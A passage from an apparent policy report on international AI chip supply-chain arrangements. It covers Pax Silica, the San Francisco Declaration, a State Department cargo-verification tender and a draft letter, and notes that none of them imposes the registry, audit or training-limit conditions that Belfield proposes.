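Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the nearest thing to a club of chip suppliers, but it has no conditions of the kind Belfield proposes. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

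Some commentators saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip industry, but the State Department has consistently described its purpose as AI more than semiconductors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers investment, reliable suppliers and protection against unfair trade. Its signatories promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration contains no chip registry, audits, safeguards or limits on which AI models members may train. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions critics who find the group unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States.

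Ten governments went somewhat further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The signatories include the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

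A State Department project faintly resembles Belfield's chain of custody. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding. The system would use cryptographic records of shipments and give approved cargo faster processing. By mid-November no winner had been publicly confirmed, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Such a system might help find diverted chips, but customs records cannot show what a buyer does with chips after they arrive.

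The State Department has drafted a letter telling governments that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", Reuters reported in August. The apparent target was a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings warns that the wording could also cover independent projects among American allies. If Washington enforced it, the rule would restrict members' choice of partners but not what AI models they train.
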